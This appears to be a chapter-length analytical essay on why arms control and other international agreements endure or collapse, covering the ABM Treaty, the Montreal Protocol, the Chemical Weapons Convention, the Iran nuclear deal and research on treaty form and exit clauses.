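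American officials supported these terms for opposite reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reconstructs the argument from government records. Smith's agency and the State Department thought missile defences were dangerous whoever built them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird thought American technology would eventually win a race in defences and wanted twelve sites. The Senate funded the first phase of that plan in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird concluded that Congress wouldn't pay for a large system and decided to hold the Soviet Union to a small one as well. His side made sure the treaty allowed research on new kinds of defence and gave each party a right to withdraw. Laird and his allies saw the treaty as a way to gain time until better technology arrived.

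The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty defined a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. An agreed statement added that if systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, were developed later, the parties would discuss limits on them. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative to develop missile defences that might include space-based lasers. Two years later his administration announced that the treaty's ban on testing space-based systems covered only the kinds of component that existed in 1972, so it was free to develop and test lasers in space. Opponents replied that the word "currently" meant the list was only an example. They also said officials had told the Senate in 1972 that the ban covered future technology. Congress withheld money for tests that would violate the original interpretation, and the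 Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

Shorter-range defences, which the treaty did not limit, became a further problem as their interceptors got faster and more like the ones it did limit. In September 1997 the United States and Russia signed demarcation agreements to distinguish the two kinds. The agreements allowed interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres a second if they were not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The two sides couldn't agree on a full rule for faster interceptors and settled for the same limits on test targets. President Bill Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, which would probably have rejected them.

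In 1998 North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan, and the next year Congress made it official policy to deploy a national missile defence. Clinton asked Russia to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow one, but Russia refused, and he left the decision on deployment to his successor. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia then declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

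### Did technology end the ABM Treaty?

The changing missile threat explains the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty better than improved technology does. A system that was hopeless against thousands of Soviet warheads might stop a handful from North Korea, so the spread of missiles to small hostile states made a modest defence more valuable. The technology was still limited. By December 2004 the United States had only five interceptors in Alaska, and experts disputed whether they would work.

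The Soviet collapse left Russia less able to retaliate if the United States left the treaty. In 1972 the Soviet Union could have answered an American missile defence with hundreds of extra missiles. Between 1990 and 1999 Russia's economic output fell from about $516 billion to $195 billion, while America's grew from $5.9 trillion to $9.6 trillion. Reagan's missile defence plan was far more ambitious than Bush's, but the treaty survived it. At that time the Soviet Union was still a superpower and Democrats in Congress defended the existing terms. By Bush's presidency, in the model from earlier sections, the United States' surplus from the deal had shrunk, and Russia could no longer do much to restore it.

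American politics decided when the treaty ended. By the late 1990s, the officials and senators who shared Laird's view thought the time he had wanted to gain was up. A Democratic president might have kept the treaty longer or continued trying to amend it. But Clinton also wanted a limited defence that the treaty didn't allow, which suggests that at least the original terms were at risk whoever won the 2000 election. The Soviet collapse probably mattered most, since the treaty had held at times despite new technology and a hostile Senate majority.

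A 2022 study of nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow tries to weigh such causes across fifty years. It names three factors: whether both governments shield arms control from their other disputes, whether it has domestic support in the United States, and how new missile technology spreads, both within the two arsenals and to other states. The study concludes that the agreements of 1972 to 2001 succeeded only when all three were favourable. Its accounts of the main episodes, from that period and after, come down to this:

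| Episode | Shielded from other disputes? | US support? | New technology managed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force |
| SALT II, 1979 | No | No | No | Never in force |
| First INF talks, 1981–83 | No | Disputed | No | Talks broke down |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force |
| START I, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force |
| START II, late 1990s | Only partly | Weak | No | Never in force |
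| New START, 2010 | Yes | Weak | No | In force |

The three factors rise and fall together in almost every row, so these cases can't show how much each one mattered. According to the study, no single factor explains the record. New START is the main exception to the pattern. It took effect even though Republicans fought it and Russia got no limit on American missile defences, which suggests willingness to shield the process may matter more than the other two factors.

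The factors are also hard to measure independently of the outcome. The best evidence that two governments shielded their talks is that the talks succeeded. The technology column has the same problem. American work on missile defence continued throughout the INF talks, but between 1983 and 1987 Moscow stopped making limits on it a condition of a deal. The study is better read as a careful history of what went wrong than as a test of causes.

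### How the Montreal Protocol adapts

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Although it isn't an arms control agreement, its members have had to deal with new science and new substitutes ever since they signed it.

The Montreal Protocol limits each country's production and consumption (production plus imports minus exports). It weights each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer, so a tonne of the fire-extinguishing gas halon 1301 counts as much as ten tonnes of the most common CFC. A cap on total tonnage would have had the same flaw as SALT's launcher limits, because companies could have switched to smaller amounts of more harmful chemicals.

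Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical, or change its weight, through what the protocol calls an adjustment. If they can't agree, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes most developing members and most developed ones. An adjustment binds every member six months after the official notice, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice members have always reached consensus. They used adjustments to speed up the original timetable for developed countries within five years:

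| Meeting | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve by 1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | End by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End by 1994 |

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members have passed several, extending the agreement each time a substitute for CFCs became a problem. Companies replaced CFCs first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Copenhagen amendment of 1992 put limits on HCFCs. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to cut HFCs by at least 80% by the late 2040s, and more than 160 have ratified it.

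Limits on trade with outsiders gave countries a reason to join. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members, and later stopped selling to them too, so each new member made staying out more expensive for the rest. Suppose staying out saves a country $10 million on chemicals but costs it $100,000 in lost trade with each member. With 60 members it loses $6 million and stays out, but with 120 it loses $12 million and joins. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, a fund to cover their costs. China and India joined after the members had agreed to set up the fund. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol.

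### New entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals invented after members signed. Its three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check. An unlisted poison is still illegal as a weapon, but a state can hide it more easily.

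In March 2018 attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. They used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet nerve agents that weren't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of these chemicals. Under the convention, such technical changes don't need ratification and take effect automatically if no member objects. Russia objected and proposed its own list, so the question went to the full conference of members. In November 2019 the members agreed by consensus to add chemicals from both proposals. This was the first change ever made to the schedules, and it took effect in June 2020.

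Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. International inspectors found a nerve agent in his samples that closely resembled the new entries but wasn't one of them. The US State Department also questions Russia's compliance with the convention in its annual reports, according to the Congressional Research Service. The members had kept the lists nearly up to date, and the general ban covered what the lists missed, but neither could restrain a member willing to break the rules.

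### Adaptation or an easy problem?

The Montreal Protocol might have lasted because its members could change it easily, or because the problem was easy. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Replacing the chemicals cost far less than the skin cancers that a thinner ozone layer would have caused, so a large country like the United States gained from cutting its own use whatever others did. Rival states seldom gain from limiting their own weapons unless the others do the same.

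Replacing CFCs was harder in 1987 than it looks now. DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, and resumed it in 1986 when limits began to look likely. The prospect of regulation created a market for substitutes, which then made stricter rules affordable. This worked only because chemists could find safe replacements within a few years. Pressure to limit bombers was unlikely to produce a harmless replacement for them.

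Cheating also remained possible. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. China had little reason to defend illegal foam factories, so detecting the emissions was enough to prompt enforcement.

The ABM Treaty had a standing commission, reviews every five years and an amendment procedure, but these weren't enough once the parties' interests diverged. The parties amended the treaty in 1974 to give up their second permitted sites, which neither much wanted. They couldn't agree on an amendment in 2000, when the United States wanted a national defence and Russia opposed it. Whaling isn't a technology, but attempts to regulate it met a similar problem. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits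 by a three-quarters vote, and in 1982 it voted to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected, as the rules allow, and still hunts, while Japan left in 2019 to resume commercial hunting. A quick way to change the rules may even speed up an exit if the new rules take away what a member most wants to keep.

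## How much depends on domestic politics?

The ABM Treaty ended after a Republican won the White House, and the Washington naval limits ended after officers who resented them took over Japan's navy. Other causes had already weakened both agreements, but a change in who held power at home determined when they ended. This effect is easiest to study in the United States, because a president can make the same promise to another country by treaty or by executive agreement, and a treaty is much harder to conclude.

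The United States can make an international agreement as a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement, which does not. Congress usually authorises executive agreements in advance with a general law on the subject, and a few rest on the president's own powers. International law treats treaties and executive agreements as equally binding.

### Treaties and executive agreements

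Scholars disagree about whether treaties or agreements approved by Congress are more reliable. Oona Hathaway argued in 2008 that treaties are weaker, because a president can withdraw from one without Congress but usually needs Congress to drop an agreement it approved. Lisa Martin argued that treaties signal a more believable promise, because winning 67 votes in the Senate takes time and favours, and a president who expects to break the promise won't bother.

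In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko tested the two views with survival analysis. He took all 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012 in the State Department's annual list of treaties in force, and counted an agreement as ended when the department dropped it from the list. Only 5% were treaties. A fifth of all the agreements had ended, after 7.3 years on average.

He used a Cox model, in which each feature of an agreement multiplies its hazard by a fixed amount:

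hazard at age t = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at each age, x is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and β is estimated from the data. A negative β means that treaties are less likely to end. Nyarko's estimate stayed clearly negative when he controlled for the president who signed, the subject, the partner country and the balance of parties in Washington. It also stayed negative when he excluded the shortest-lived 10% of executive agreements, in case those were the ones Congress had no part in.

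Nyarko illustrates the gap with a typical agreement from 1982. He puts the chance that it had ended by 2012 at 0.15 if it was a treaty and 0.5 if it was an executive agreement. These figures appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk from each year, rather than probabilities. They convert to probabilities of about 14% and 39%, which match the 0.14 and 0.4 he gives elsewhere for the same agreement and are still far apart.

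To test the signalling account, Nyarko split the agreements by how much support the president had in the Senate when signing. If treaties are more credible because winning Senate approval takes political effort, they should outlast executive agreements by more when the Senate is hostile. The estimate of β was −1.315 with low support and −1.171 with high support, so a treaty's hazard of ending was about 27% of an executive agreement's in the first case and 31% in the second. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small. Nyarko calls the result preliminary, because the president's party usually held between 45 and 55 seats and every treaty needed votes from both parties.

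### Does the Senate make agreements last?

Even a solid finding that Senate-approved agreements last longer would not show why. Senate approval might make an agreement durable by committing both parties to it, or presidents might send the Senate the agreements that were going to last anyway. Martin's signalling account mostly fits the second explanation, since it treats the vote as a sign of how serious a president already is. If it is right, requiring a half-hearted president to use a treaty would not make him keep it.

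Two features of the data add to the doubt. First, Nyarko counts planned expiries as endings, including that of START I, which ran its full fifteen years. If presidents use executive agreements for temporary business, such as joint research projects, those agreements will end sooner even if no one breaks a promise. Second, the data leave out agreements that the Senate would not approve, such as SALT II, which would have been unlikely to last.

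Extradition comes closest to a clean test of whether making an agreement a treaty helps it last. Presidents are pushed towards treaties there, however long they expect the agreement to last, because of doubts about whether an executive agreement is legally enough to hand someone over. But 94% of extradition agreements are treaties, so there are almost no executive agreements to compare them with.

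The evidence is thinner still for arms control. Only 1% of the defence agreements were treaties. Nyarko's typical agreement is a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan, so his estimate for the treaty version relies mostly on how treaties did in other subjects, such as tax and crime. The best-known arms control agreements don't fit the result well either. The Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties by huge majorities, but later presidents withdrew from both. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve joining a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether he could.

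### Treaty sceptics

A QCA published in 2022 looks at American arms control directly. It covers 24 decisions between 1963 and 2021, from the first nuclear test ban to the extension of New START. In 15 of them the United States joined or extended an agreement, and in nine it refused one, failed to ratify it or left. The analysis scored each decision on four conditions:

- whether the president was a Republican
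- whether conservative Republicans were strong in the Senate, judged by their number and their voting records
- whether the terms lacked reciprocity, because a rival got a better deal, a major power stayed out or both American parties agreed that someone was cheating
- whether the Cold War was over

| Outcome | President | Other conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or leave | Democrat | Terms lacked reciprocity | SALT II, the mine ban, the test-ban treaty |
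| Refuse or leave | Republican | Strong conservatives in the Senate | Leaving the INF and Open Skies treaties |
| Join or extend | Democrat | Reciprocal terms | New START |
| Join or extend | Republican | Weaker conservatives, during the Cold War | SALT I, the INF Treaty |

These combinations account for 21 of the 24 decisions. The other three are the signing of START I, the signing of the 2002 Moscow Treaty on warhead numbers, and the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. All three have identical scores on the four conditions, so the conditions can't explain why the United States signed two of these treaties and left the other.

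The pattern fits the view of many historians that the Republican Party moved from negotiating most of the Cold War treaties to distrusting binding limits in general. It is weaker evidence about whether agreements last, because most of the nine refusals concern agreements that the United States never joined. Only three decisions ended US participation in a treaty already in force. Republican presidents made all three, but the analysis can't explain one of them, the ABM withdrawal.

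The sample also contains only decisions, so a president who stays in a treaty year after year never appears in it. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States stayed in the NPT and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, even though it had both a Republican president and a strong conservative bloc. The INF Treaty shows most clearly what a change of president does. Officials under both Barack Obama and Trump accused Russia of violating it, but Obama's tried to bring Russia back into compliance, while Trump's withdrew. However, Trump took office after years of failed talks, so party doesn't fully explain the difference.

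### Signed but never ratified

Domestic politics can stop an agreement before it takes effect. Sánchez García and colleagues used the database at Uppsala to measure the share of each treaty's signatories that had not ratified it. The share was 28% for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales between countries.

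The study found that three design features made no significant difference: the number of verification mechanisms, whether the agreement had dispute procedures, and whether it had two parties or many. If anything, agreements with more checks had slightly smaller gaps.

A null result like this one rules out only large effects. If all 128 agreements in the database counted equally, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. But a few agreements account for most of the gap, and in a two-party agreement the only possible values are zero, half and all. If only thirty agreements were informative, the correlation would have to be about 0.5 for the same chance of detection. Negotiators also avoid terms they expect parliaments to refuse, which would hide an effect of design even in a large sample.

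The data don't show what causes the gap. Sánchez García and colleagues suspect domestic politics, based on earlier research and individual cases.

Counting signatories equally also hides the cases that matter most. More than 90% of the states that signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have ratified it, so the gap between signatures and ratifications is small. Yet the treaty has never taken effect, because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States, which has not ratified it.

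Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 67 needed. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small tests and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. Senator Jim Inhofe complained that the treaty would bind the United States while its adversaries went on testing. Republicans held 55 seats, and Clinton had never built the support he needed among them.

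The United States kept to the nuclear testing moratorium it began in 1992 for more than two decades after the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. It had already carried out over a thousand tests, more than any other country, and its laboratories could study old warheads with computers and smaller experiments. A government can refrain from something it has little use for without ratifying a treaty. But other states can rely less on that restraint, since a president can drop it without notice.

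### Why political upheaval can produce agreements

So far, domestic politics has mostly threatened agreements, but Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival state also makes formal agreements more likely. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests make outsiders less sure how the rival will behave. By her definition, uncertainty is greatest when a state thinks its rival is equally likely to have strong or weak reasons to cheat.

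New uncertainty about whether the other side will cheat has different effects depending on what the states believed before. States that trusted each other may have relied on unwritten restraint, and uncertainty leads them to hedge by writing the terms down and exchanging some information. States that expected cheating had no agreement, and uncertainty gives them a reason to risk one, but only with intrusive monitoring.

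An invented example shows how the same calculation can lead to both paths. Suppose an arms race is worth 0 to a state. Unwritten restraint is worth 10 if the rival is honest and −20 if it cheats. A light agreement is worth 9 or −10, because it adds a small burden but limits the damage from cheating. An intrusive agreement is worth 6 or −2, because it adds a larger burden and limits the damage further.

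| Chance that the rival would cheat | Unwritten restraint | Light agreement | Intrusive agreement | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 8.1 | 5.6 | Unwritten restraint |
| 20% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 | Light agreement |
| 60% | −8.0 | −2.4 | 1.2 | Intrusive agreement |
| 90% | −17.0 | −8.1 | −1.2 | Arms race |

A friendly pair hedges when its estimate of the chance of cheating rises from 5% to 20%, and a hostile pair takes a risk when its estimate falls from 90% to 60%. The hostile pair still thinks cheating is more likely than not, so an agreement can make sense even if neither side trusts the other.

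Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to accept limits and how much verification to demand. A few months earlier, Mikhail Gorbachev's aides had tried to work out what the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections meant for Reagan. The two governments signed the treaty that December.

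This can be true even though Leeds and Savun found that allies were more likely to break their promises after a member's political institutions changed. Vaynman explains when states sign agreements, while Leeds and Savun explain when agreements end. A new government makes an agreement more likely where none exists and puts an existing one at risk.

The two effects may be connected. In the example, the hostile pair signs when the estimate is 60%. If the new leader turns out to be as hostile as the last one, the estimate returns to 90% and the agreement is worth less than an arms race. Agreements signed during upheaval may therefore be unusually likely to fail once the uncertainty ends, though Vaynman's argument doesn't cover that stage.

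### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran nuclear deal went through both stages. In 2013 Iranian voters elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation, and serious negotiations followed within months. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to run only about 5,000 of its 19,000 installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Most of these limits were to last ten or fifteen years. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions.

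Obama made the Iran nuclear deal a political commitment, which is weaker than a treaty or an executive agreement. According to Sánchez García and colleagues, he did this to avoid the Senate. He had little choice if he wanted a deal, because every Republican senator and four Democrats opposed it. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders, warning that the next president could cancel whatever Obama signed.

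The limits on Iran's nuclear program took effect in January 2016. Over the next two years the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to them, apart from two small overruns in 2016 on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Trump pulled out in May 2018 and restored American sanctions for reasons other than Iran's compliance with the limits. He objected that the limits were temporary and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, attributes the decision to Trump's loathing of Obama and a false belief that he could force Iran into a better deal.

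Iran kept to the limits for another year while the European governments tried to make up for the lost trade but largely failed. From mid-2019 Iran broke the limits one at a time. In December 2020 its parliament, by then under conservative control, passed a law requiring higher enrichment and less access for inspectors. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. Joe Biden wanted to restore the deal, but Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. Biden could not give one, and the talks failed.

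In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. United Nations sanctions returned that year. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war, and Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons, the United States promised to end all sanctions, and the two sides agreed to dilute Iran's enriched uranium under international supervision. Negotiators had sixty days to settle the rest. Hussain (2026), in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one*, reported that analysts saw this as the old trade of nuclear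 limits for sanctions relief.

Fighting resumed two weeks after the memorandum was announced. The two sides met to discuss carrying out its terms, but the peace talks never opened. The memorandum's sixty days ran out on 17 August with no announced extension, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026), but the Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* relayed a Saudi television report that the ceasefire would continue.

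On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association thinks action there is unlikely, because Russia and China voted against the referral and both have a veto (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Murphy reported on 19 November that inspectors had not entered the bombed sites since June 2025 (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium, and in the latest quarter inspectors inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

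An American election very probably decided the fate of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Hillary Clinton, who supported it, lost in 2016 by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states. It is much less clear that a stronger legal form would have saved the deal. Trump also withdrew from the INF and Open Skies treaties, both of which the Senate had approved. The Senate would have rejected a treaty with Iran in 2015 anyway. Republican opposition caused both the deal's weak legal form and its early end. Nyarko's data have the same selection problem, because political opposition can affect both an agreement's legal form and how long it lasts.

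Domestic opposition alone doesn't explain how easily the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Perkovich writes that many foreign observers think American wealth and military power let the United States leave agreements without much penalty. Other countries' banks and companies mostly obeyed the new American sanctions, even where their governments objected. A weaker state with the same divided politics would have faced a heavier penalty for leaving.

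### Authoritarian governments

Domestic politics also matters in states without competitive elections. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating is less risky for a government that has no rival parties, free press or independent organisations to expose it. The Soviet biological weapons programme is consistent with this, as it ran for years without a public scandal at home.

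This contrast is too simple, though, because Russia also formally withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty and the CFE Treaty. It also rests largely on two countries, which differ in wealth, alliances and much else besides their politics. Still, if it holds, agreements with authoritarian states need more verification, and agreements with democracies need more protection against withdrawal after an election.

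Authoritarian leaders can usually avoid a hard vote in a legislature, but they still have to manage the people who keep the regime in power. Iran's Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said in June that he had permitted the memorandum despite holding a "different view" of what it should contain. He added that future talks would not mean accepting the enemy's position, which left him free to disown the result. In China, according to Sánchez García and colleagues, ratification depends on strategic calculation and on bargaining between the foreign ministry, the armed forces and other agencies. China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996 and had not ratified it a quarter of a century later.

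By Martin's logic, easy domestic approval also has a drawback, because it gives a rival less reason to believe a leader's promise. Leaders who stay in power for decades may partly make up for this, since they will still be in office to face the consequences of breaking a promise.

### The price of support

Organised interests can block an agreement or demand concessions for accepting it. Perkovich argues that an American president needs the support of military leaders, and usually wins it by funding weapons that the agreement doesn't limit. Senator Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary, complained in 1972 that the SALT talks were being used to push Congress into more arms spending. To get New START through the Senate, Obama raised planned spending on modernising the nuclear arsenal to $85 billion. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty and 26 against.

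The modernization funding promised in the New START bargain probably made the treaty possible, and it also gave the weapons laboratories and their contractors a reason not to fight it. But payments of this kind shift effort into whatever the agreement leaves out, much as the 1972 launcher limits did, so they can win political support for an agreement while removing much of its effect.

Officials can also do the reverse and support talks to win money for weapons. Perkovich describes how Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Reagan in 1981 to propose eliminating intermediate-range missiles, partly to keep Congress paying for new ones. Gorbachev surprised Washington by agreeing to the proposal six years later.

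Private groups matter most when an agreement affects their business or their members' habits. The National Rifle Association campaigned against the Arms Trade Treaty as a threat to gun owners, and Trump announced at its annual meeting that he was withdrawing the American signature. The American chemical industry lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Its companies didn't make poison gas, but they stood to lose sales if the Senate rejected it, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26.

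## Do exit clauses and fixed terms help or hurt?

Legislators who vote on an agreement often want to know how their country could get out of it. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, urged Reagan to insist on a right to withdraw from the INF Treaty, in case the Soviet advantage in tanks made nuclear missiles necessary again. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (Rodgers and Williams, 2023) considers the withdrawal clause essential to bringing the treaty about. Trump used the clause to withdraw the United States in 2019.

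An exit clause attracts members because it protects them against surprises, but it also makes leaving easier. In an invented example, a state is deciding whether to join a ban on a weapon. It sees a 50% chance that all goes well, making membership worth 10, a 30% chance of an annoyance, such as a trade quarrel, making staying worth −2, and a 20% chance of an emergency, such as a neighbour rearming, making staying worth −40. Leaving also has drawbacks, namely delay and damage to the state's reputation, and the exit clause largely determines how serious they are.

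| Cost of leaving | When the state would leave | Value of joining | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Annoyance or emergency | 5.0 | Yes |
| 5 | Emergency only | 3.4 | Yes |
| 20 | Emergency only | 0.4 | Barely |
| 30 | Emergency only | −1.6 | No |
| Exit impossible | Never | −3.6 | No |

The other members would want an exit penalty between 2 and 22, high enough that the state won't leave over a minor annoyance but low enough that it will still join.

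A state that can't lawfully leave an agreement may stay and break the rules in secret. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) argues that a lawful exit shows some respect for the rules, because the state announces its departure and opens itself to scrutiny. But exit can also discredit the agreement among the remaining members, and an exit clause doesn't always prevent cheating. The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice, but it stayed and built biological weapons in secret.

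### The terms negotiators can choose

The standard exit clause lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Rodgers and Williams list the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty and New START among the treaties that use it. The departing state decides for itself which events are extraordinary, so the clause rules out very few reasons for leaving. The United States invoked it in 2001 over new missile threats and in 2019 over Russian cheating, and North Korea invoked it to leave the NPT.

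In 2010 Russia tried to settle in advance what would count as an "extraordinary event" under New START, declaring that a threatening build-up of American missile defences would qualify. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, replied that such statements don't change anyone's legal obligations.

Negotiators also choose how long the agreement runs, how much notice a leaver must give and whether it must explain itself.

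| Agreement | Duration | Notice | Must the leaver give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Yes |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | Yes |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | Yes |
| START I | 15 years, renewable for five years at a time | 6 months | Yes |
| Moscow Treaty (SORT) | To the end of 2012 | 3 months | No |
| New START | 10 years, plus one extension of up to five | 3 months | Yes |
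| Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | 1 year, after four years of membership | No |

Strictly speaking, an unlimited treaty with six months' notice binds a state for only six months at a time. In practice, a government that does nothing stays bound under an unlimited treaty but is eventually free under a fixed term. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty combined the two. It ran to the end of 1936 and would then have continued until two years after a party gave notice. The 1930 London tonnage limits expired at the end of their term.

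A waiting period is a minimum time before a member may give notice that it is leaving. The Paris climate agreement has a three-year waiting period and a one-year notice period. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only in November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and Biden rejoined within months. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the waiting period had run out, so the second exit took a year. A waiting period can therefore outlast a hostile government, but only early in a state's membership, and it can't make that government carry out the agreement in the meantime.

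Some treaties also schedule regular review conferences, which let members update the terms without anyone threatening to leave. Their value depends on what the members can agree on. The Biological Weapons Convention holds a review every five years, and since 1986 its members have promised to declare their biological defence research and unusual outbreaks of disease. Rodgers and Williams report that only 98 of the 185 members did so in 2022, the best year on record.

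### Research on clauses and signatures

Most of the statistical work concerns what states write into agreements and which agreements they sign. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied 86 agreements and found longer notice periods where members face an enforcement problem, meaning that each would gain by cheating while the others comply. Koremenos later found longer waiting periods where governments might go back on their word, as Helfer (2019) notes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. Negotiators seem to make exit slower when they are more worried about it.

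This doesn't show that slower exits make agreements last. As with inspections, selection bias could make agreements with long notice periods end more often than others, even if the notice helps them last.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) uses data on 619 agreements, mainly from 2004 to 2014. It finds that states were more likely to sign an agreement with a relatively long notice period, although few agreements have one. This counts against the idea that easy exit is what attracts members. A long notice period restrains a state from leaving quickly, but it also protects that state from other members' sudden departure.

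Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer the kinds of clause they have signed before. They suggest this is because the same advisers work on many treaties and like what they know. If so, some agreements have long or short notice periods out of habit, not because of how long anyone expected them to last. Comparing the lifespans of those agreements would be a fairer test of whether notice periods matter than comparing agreements whose negotiators chose the terms carefully. Peacock and colleagues didn't run that test because they studied who signs.

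In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that among international organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that need unanimity. States want to be able to leave if others can outvote them. This is relevant to agreements that members can tighten by vote, as the whaling commission did in 1982.

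Daßler and colleagues also warn that an exit clause can be useful even if it is never used, because the threat of exit can win concessions. The United States announced in 1975 that it would leave the International Labour Organization, which it considered too political. It left in 1977 and rejoined in 1980 after the organisation changed course.

### Research on actual exits

Helfer's 2005 article counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. If the average treaty had twenty members for twenty-five years each, there was one exit for every 1,800 years of membership. These averages are invented, but exit would be rare under any plausible ones.

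The count also includes cases where countries left an agreement to join its replacement. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as they joined the World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept the new rules or lose the access to both markets that the old agreement gave them. Such withdrawals look like failures in a list of exits, even though cooperation grew.

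In 2019, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied when states leave intergovernmental organisations, using data on 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, when other states had left, and when few of the members were democracies. Nationalist governments, which are often blamed for withdrawals, were not the main explanation.

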